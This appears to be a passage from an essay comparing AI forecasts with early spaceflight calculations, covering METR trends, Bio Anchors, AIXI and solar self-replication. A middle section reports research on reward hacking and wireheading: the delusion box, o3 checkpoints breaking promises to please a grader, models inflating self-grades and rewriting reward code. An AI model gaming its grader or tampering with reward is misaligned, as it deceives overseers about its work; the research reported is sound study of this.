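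The same audit compares seven models that METR measured on both its old and new task sets. A tenfold difference between models on the old set became roughly a sixteenfold difference on the new one. With the same models and release dates, a doubling time of 200 days on the old set would fall to about 166 days on the new one. METR's doubling time may not be affected much by errors in estimating how long people take, but it still depends on which tasks METR chooses.

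Forecasters can leave a margin for error by claiming less. Under the simple formula, Kokotajlo's April figures implied a 43-month wait for the automated coder. If the horizon doubled only half as fast, the wait would be 86 months, and a forecast of "within ten years" would still be correct. The margin would not help if the trend stopped, or if a long horizon turned out to be the wrong target.

Independent studies of how to scale AI models have been less reassuring than independent derivations of the rocket equation, because their results conflicted. Researchers at OpenAI concluded in 2020 that a model's size should grow much faster than its training text, but two years later Hoffmann's team found that both should grow at the same rate. Other researchers later traced the disagreement to details such as which parameters each team had counted.

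Forecasts of dates have agreed more closely, but that did not make them reliable. In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) pointed out that four of Cotra's six methods gave dates within twenty years of 2050. The forecasting site Metaculus gave 2052, and a survey of 352 AI experts gave 2062. He wondered whether the dates agreed because they were right or because people had adjusted their numbers until they looked reasonable. Most forecasters have since moved to much earlier dates.

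### The brain as proof of possibility

The human brain is made of ordinary matter, runs on about 20 watts and can learn almost any kind of intellectual work, so general intelligence is physically possible. Spaceflight had no comparable working example before 1957. The nearest thing was the Moon, which showed that a heavy object can stay in orbit but not how to put one there.

Nobody has found a physical process in the brain that a computer could not simulate in principle, and in some fields AI has already done work that someone might have thought only a brain could do. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson discussed it in *The Mathocalypse*. In November, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and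 OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s that some formulas take an impractically large number of additions and multiplications to compute.

AI has already proved major theorems, so we no longer need a forecast to know that it can, just as people after Sputnik no longer needed the rocket equation to know that satellites were possible. The proofs are weaker evidence about what AI can do in other kinds of work, because a computer can check a proof but can't easily check whether a business plan or a law is good.

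A forecaster can learn little from the brain about how to build AI. Evolution produced the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and engineers may succeed by a completely different method, as they did with aircraft that don't flap their wings.

It also gives only a vague idea of how much computing is needed. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The middle of that range comes from assuming about 10¹⁵ connections between nerve cells, each carrying about one signal a second, with each signal counted as one operation. If the amount of computing people can afford grows tenfold every two years, going from the low end of the range to the high end would take eight years. Even with an exact figure, we wouldn't know how much computing it takes to train such a machine.

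The brain gives no date at all. It was as good a proof of possibility in 1850 as it is now.

### A ship as large as the Moon

In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will build spaceships. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that a ship as large as the Moon could too. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is about 200 metres long, and the length of the largest ships doubles every 18 years. He takes the Moon to be 350 km wide, so ships have to become 1,750 times longer. That takes 10.8 doublings, or 194 years, so he forecasts the first spaceship for 2052. Alexander chose the numbers to match the median date in Cotra's report.

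The Moon is about 3,475 km wide, but correcting this tenfold error only moves the date to about 2111. The forecast fails because a ship's length has nothing to do with whether it can leave the Earth. Sputnik, for example, was 58 cm across. Alexander worried that Cotra had made the same mistake by extrapolating computing power when the real obstacle was that nobody knew how to make a machine think.

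He also gave a reply on her behalf. With unlimited computing, a developer who understood very little could repeat evolution, or play Go by searching every possible game. Better understanding would then only reduce the computing required, and Cotra had allowed for that as progress in algorithms. Alexander's Victorian answers that one could stand a long ship on its end and climb it into space. The climber would reach the height of an orbit but not its speed, and would fall on letting go. The reply is stronger than this joke suggests, because an exhaustive search really would play perfect Go with enough computing.

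Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of AI, objected that computing was no better than electricity use as a measure for forecasting AI. The brain uses 20 watts, but nobody expects general intelligence to arrive when computers can use 20 watts. Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, answered that he would take electricity use seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more, and had roughly matched insects' abilities when it used about as much power as they do. He thought computing met this standard. This is a sensible way to choose a variable. Steamships got no closer to flying as they grew longer, but AI systems have generally improved with more computing.

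Computing turned out to be a good variable, but Cotra misjudged how fast algorithms would improve. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander 2026) reports that she expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the real figure was 3, according to Epoch's data. She had based her estimate mainly on one study of image recognition, and had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. With the growth in computing included, her estimates implied that the effective computing available for training would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

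Alexander puts the gap to general intelligence in Cotra's model at about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes 22 years at a steady growth rate of 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithms reduces the 22 years to 13, so that figure accounts for most of the difference. John Crox put Epoch's figures into an updated version of the model and got a date of 2030. Alexander therefore calls the original forecast about twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with what forecasters now expect, since general intelligence by Cotra's definition has not arrived.

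### How long will the trends last?

People who doubt AI forecasts often point out that no exponential trend can continue forever. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) agrees but argues that this doesn't tell us when a trend will end. Most of his examples are of people who expected a trend to end too soon. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters have made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. He also mentions a trend that did stall, the air speed record, which has been stuck at about 3,500 km/h.

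An engineer could have worked out the top speed of a jet engine, just as Tsiolkovsky worked out the highest exhaust velocity that hydrogen could give. Nobody has done this for AI. Alexander suggests that someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In a simple version of this rule, the chance that a trend of T years changes within the next t years is

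t / (T + t)

If the current era of AI began in 2019, T is seven years, and the chance of a change is 22% within two years and 34% within the 43 months that Kokotajlo's figures implied. But these chances depend on the start date. If we count from 2024, when METR's trend became steeper, T is about three years and the chance of a change within two years is 40%. The change could also be another acceleration.

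Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the most careful sceptics of forecasts of rapid AI progress. In *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), they argued that scaling laws predict loss and that no similar regularity exists for new abilities. They thought scaling might continue for a while or might already be over. AI has since become far more capable, partly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so their doubts about what larger models alone could achieve were not a good forecast of AI as a whole.

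In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between what AI can do, what products companies make with it, and how quickly people change the way they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades for similar reasons. This is their main argument, and it does not depend on when scaling ends. It is a strong objection to forecasts that go straight from test scores to economic change, but a weaker one to forecasts about research inside AI companies, which can start using a new model as soon as they have trained it.

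They also made a testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

### The rocket alignment problem

A forecast of how capable AI will become does not cover whether its developers will be able to control it. Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, compares controlling AI with aiming a rocket. It is set in a world where people have aircraft and are thinking about rockets but have not discovered Newton's laws or calculus.

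A character called Alfonso thinks a pilot can point the rocket at the Moon and steer along the way. Beth, a mathematician, answers that nobody can describe a path that would get there. In reality the Moon moves at about 1 km/s, so it travels some 260,000 km during a three-day flight. Alfonso suggests aiming ahead of it, but Beth says this would not work either. He has left out gravity, which bends the rocket's path.

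Beth's institute is studying how fast a cannonball would have to go to circle an airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. She replies that anyone who could plan a real Moon flight would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. The answer is orbital velocity, which takes one line to derive from Newton's laws. MIRI worked on similarly simplified problems about AI, such as how an AI could be confident that a successor it designed would keep the same goals.

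The analogy gives a good reason to work on simple problems, but it doesn't prove that controlling AI requires a theory as fundamental as Newton's. Developers might learn to control AI by testing weaker systems, much as engineers learned to cool rocket engines by firing them. Those who agree with Yudkowsky answer that methods that work on weaker systems may fail on an AI cleverer than its testers.

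The dialogue also gives no reason to expect capable AI later rather than sooner, since developers have made AI much more capable without the theory Yudkowsky wanted. He later concluded that his own attempts to find that theory had failed. In rocketry the theory came first, and Newton's laws were more than two centuries old by the time engineers built an engine that could reach orbit.

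## Can paper designs show what advanced AI could do or build?

Some authors copy Tsiolkovsky's method instead of extending trends. They fix a design or a set of assumptions and calculate what follows from it.

Engineers can test only systems that already exist, so Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, propose using mathematics to work out how whole classes of future AI would behave. They cite spaceflight calculations made before Sputnik as a precedent and write that these "enabled" the first spacecraft, which is truer of Oberth's work than of Clarke's. They admit that they are stretching Drexler's idea of exploratory engineering and that their models might never lead to a useful design.

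### AIXI and the delusion box

Their models descend from AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent, a system that acts, observes the result and receives a reward in the form of a number. It chooses each action in four steps:

1. It treats every possible computer program as a description of how the world might work.
2. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program starts with eight times the weight of a 13-bit one.
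3. It discards the programs that contradict its observations so far.
4. It works out how much reward each course of action would bring in each remaining world, and picks the action with the best weighted average.

No computer can run AIXI, because doing so would require considering infinitely many programs, with no general way to tell which of them ever finish. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore study versions limited to finite worlds. A rough approximation of AIXI has played Pac-Man.

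In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined giving such agents a "delusion box", a program that the agent writes itself and that changes its observations before they reach it. If the reward arrives with the observations, the agent can set it to 1, the maximum, at every step. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box being real, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box is real and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is then worth at least P, and leaving it alone is worth at most

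P r̄ + (1 − P)

The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 uses the box once it is 67% sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 does so at 91%. Ring and Orseau, like Oberth when he assumed a slow exhaust, chose assumptions that make their conclusion harder to reach. They assume that if the box doesn't exist, trying it earns nothing and ignoring it earns the full reward.

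Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of agent. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also use the box, feeding themselves the observations they need. Only the knowledge-seeking agent leaves it alone, because it learns nothing from a signal it wrote itself. They also considered agents whose code the environment can rewrite. An agent that has fixed its reward at the maximum can lose reward only if something changes its code, so in a simple case it behaves the same as an agent whose only goal is survival. They present these results as "statements" with "arguments", which are less rigorous than theorems with proofs.

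Like the speed limit for single-stage rockets, the result applies to many designs but can be avoided with a different one. Hibbard proposed an agent that values what its internal model shows about the world, rather than the observations it receives. Such an agent gains nothing from the box, because the box doesn't change the world outside. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard concedes that the model has to be accurate, but answers that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes later work by Everitt and others, which similarly found that an agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward if it judges the future by its current goals.

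### Do today's models seek reward?

AIXI maximises reward by definition, but a language model does not. Developers use reward to adjust the model during training, and the finished model may pursue something else that happened to earn reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing AI that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned only to run to the right. Ring and Orseau's argument doesn't apply to such a system, so researchers have to find out whether a model seeks reward before they apply the argument to it.

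Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the program that scores the model's work. Some described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and others described one that rewards honesty. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing a task.

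| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. These versions had no safety training, and the trend was weaker on some other tasks, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used. But they show that reinforcement learning can make a model more like Ring and Orseau's agent without anyone intending it.

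Scoring well with a grader is still different from taking control of it. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) let two small language models grade their own answers and used the grades as the reward. On news summaries, one model's grades for itself rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05. The grades exceeded the true scores by about 0.92 when they affected the reward, but also by about 0.55 when they didn't. The incentive therefore explains less than half of the exaggeration on that task, though it explains nearly all of it on tasks with clear right answers.

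It is harder for a model to find and rewrite its own reward code than to type a high number. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which models first practised on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some then rewrote their reward code in a new setting, though in fewer than 1% of trials, and further training did not eliminate the behaviour. Because the practice tasks were artificial, the experiment shows that models can do this but doesn't establish that they would in ordinary use.

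Ring and Orseau identified a real kind of failure years before anyone could test a language model for it. Their formula can't predict how often the failure will happen, just as Oberth could not calculate whether his engine would survive its own heat.

AIXI also sets an upper limit on performance. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Orseau, that no agent can earn more reward than AIXI on average across all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more. They suggest that training a large model to predict text may approximate the predicting half of AIXI, but call the argument incomplete. An engineer can measure how far a real engine falls short of Tsiolkovsky's limit of 5,700 m/s, but nobody can measure how far a real AI falls short of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues add that it is hard to tell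 from the known limits on intelligence whether an AI could do a specific thing, such as cure ageing.

### Epoch's precedents

To answer such questions, Denain and Ho's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) recommends studying the technologies instead of the AI. Giving their own views and not Epoch's, they complain that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become and very little about how hard particular machines are to develop. They propose defining a technology precisely, fixing some assumptions about AI, and estimating how long the AI would take to develop the technology or what resources it would need. For example, the assumptions might be that an AI can replace any remote worker and runs on a single H100 chip.

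Denain and Ho don't think predicting what advanced AI could build requires a model of superintelligence. If a billion AIs as good as human experts could develop a machine within a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. This assumption is cautious, but it can't be used to rule a machine out, because cleverer AIs might succeed where expert-level ones failed.

The essay names Tsiolkovsky and Clarke as cases where such reasoning worked, and most of its history is right. Tsiolkovsky published 41 years before a rocket reached space, if the V-2 of 1944 counts. But he had also calculated the speeds needed for orbit and escape, which rockets first reached 54 and 56 years after he published. Clarke's proposal came 19 years before Syncom III and 24 years before the worldwide network that the essay also credits him with foreseeing.

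The essay's remark that solid fuels "wouldn't make the cut" is wrong, since the Scout rocket reached orbit on solid propellant alone in 1961. The remark is true of gunpowder, the essay's example, because even at a generous exhaust velocity of 1 km/s, a gunpowder rocket would need an overall mass ratio of about 12,000 to reach orbit. The essay also omits the weakest part of Tsiolkovsky's case, which is that he gave no tank weights.

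Epoch AI admits that it selected its examples, and that the picture might look "far less rosy" if we could see all the failed attempts. It replies that futurists' forecasts have a decent record, and that showing a plausible way to build something is easier than saying when it will exist. The second reply is sound, but it defends only part of the proposal. Epoch AI also wants to know how long AI would take, which requires estimating the speed of progress, as Hanson told Drexler. A good record of forecasts is also weak evidence of how many detailed designs failed.

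### Probes to other galaxies

Their first example is *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which calculates what it would take to send self-copying machines to every galaxy within reach. If that is easy, it is more puzzling that we see no aliens. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually copy anything nature does and automate any task. Since a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns, they suppose that a 30-gram machine could land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. Their upper limit for the machine's mass is 500 tonnes, taken from a 1980 design.

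The energy comes from solar collectors that machines build from Mercury and place around the Sun. They start with one square kilometre of panels, which by the paper's figures supplies enough power to lift about 33 kg of rock a second off the planet, half of it usable. A square metre of collector weighs 3.9 kg, so five years of lifting yields material for about 670 square kilometres more. With growth like that, the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years. Six hours of the Sun's output is then enough to launch two probes at 80% of the speed of light towards each of 760 million galaxies.

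Guns near the Sun launch the probes, but each probe has to carry a rocket to stop itself. To brake from half the speed of light with nuclear fission, it needs a mass ratio of about a million, or 31 tonnes of rocket for 30 grams of cargo. Armstrong and Sandberg set aside 5% of the rocket for engines and structure, which would normally limit the mass ratio to 20. To get past this limit, they have the rocket gradually consume its own structure as propellant. They don't explain how the engine keeps running as it is consumed. Uranium-235 cannot sustain a chain reaction with less than several hundred grams, so an ordinary fission engine would stop long before the probe was down to 30 grams. A heavier cargo would solve this, but it would need about 1,000 tonnes of rocket per kilogram.

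The next table shows how changing one assumption affects the results. The last row uses the paper's figures, and the other rows are calculated from its formulas.

| Change | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| The fission rocket is half as efficient | A 31-tonne probe | A 9,600-tonne probe |
| Dangerous dust is ten times as dense, for the fastest probes on the longest trips | 31 probes for one to arrive | About 740 trillion probes |
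| The self-copying machine weighs 500 tonnes, with fission rockets | Half an hour of sunlight | 938 years of sunlight |

Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and dust as the most vulnerable parts of the design. Both appear in an exponent, so a modest error in either can multiply the answer by hundreds or trillions. The 500-tonne machine gives them their best margin for error. Their broad conclusion could hold even if the six-hour estimate is wrong, because a delay of a thousand years would matter little to a civilisation that plans to travel between galaxies.

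Denain and Ho summarise the paper as arguing that humanity could launch such a project "within decades". Those decades begin only once people have AI and self-copying machines, which Armstrong and Sandberg expect "over the next few millennia".

### Solar panels that last a year

Damon Binder, a physicist by training at the foundation Coefficient Giving, has come closest to what Denain and Ho want. They could think of no other public example, although Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* has a similar aim and suggests that the amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder asks how fast a power system could copy itself if robots did all the work. A system that takes time T to generate the energy used to build it cannot grow at a rate faster than 1/T.

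Today's silicon panels take about a year to pay back their energy, mainly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designs a plastic film that lasts one year and weighs 100 grams per square metre. Each square metre takes 4.08 million joules to make and delivers 40 watts on average, so it pays back its energy in

4,080,000 / 40 = 102,000 seconds

or 1.2 days. Batteries for the night, converters and a 1,000 km power line raise this to 10.4 days. The factories take energy to build as well, and the faster the system grows, the less time each factory has had to earn that energy back. If g is the growth rate per day, Binder's figures give

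1/g = 10.4 + 154g

The solution is g = 0.054, which means doubling every 13 days, or every 16 days once he allows for delays. With factories like today's, doubling would take about a month.

Several parts of the design are unproven. It relies on perovskite solar cells, which nobody makes on a large scale. Its battery catalyst has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year, or 8,760 hours. Building enough cells to supply about three times the world's present power use would exhaust known reserves of caesium, one of their ingredients, though Binder expects that other recipes could avoid this limit. He also relied on Anthropic's Claude to estimate the size of the factories. But errors in this design do not grow out of control as they do in the probe's. If everything took twice as much energy to make, the doubling time would rise from 13 days to 21.

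Robots are a bigger gap in Binder's analysis. He assumes that they are plentiful, and says that robots and chips have longer supply chains that are harder to analyse from first principles. His 13 days is therefore only the limit set by energy, and something else may set a stricter one. In his model of American industry with robots in place of workers, making energy free shortens the economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) claims only a doubling roughly every year without further breakthroughs. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his work shows such an explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. But we can't call doubling in weeks possible until someone does the same calculations for robots and chips.

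Binder's study still comes closest to meeting the conditions that made the rocket calculations sound. It uses tested laws, a numerical target, a short formula, and measured energy requirements for most of its materials, and it lists the parts and their weights. Like Tsiolkovsky, though, Binder has shown only that there is enough energy, not that the rest of the machine will work. Armstrong and Sandberg also use tested laws and clear targets, but they have no measurements of a self-copying machine or of the engine that would bring it to a stop. Ring and Orseau needed no measurements because their conclusion follows from the definition of the agent, so it holds only for systems that fit that definition.

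Neither the probe study nor the solar study carries out the last of Denain and Ho's steps. Binder allows for "decades of engineering advances" in his design, but does not estimate how quickly AI could make them.
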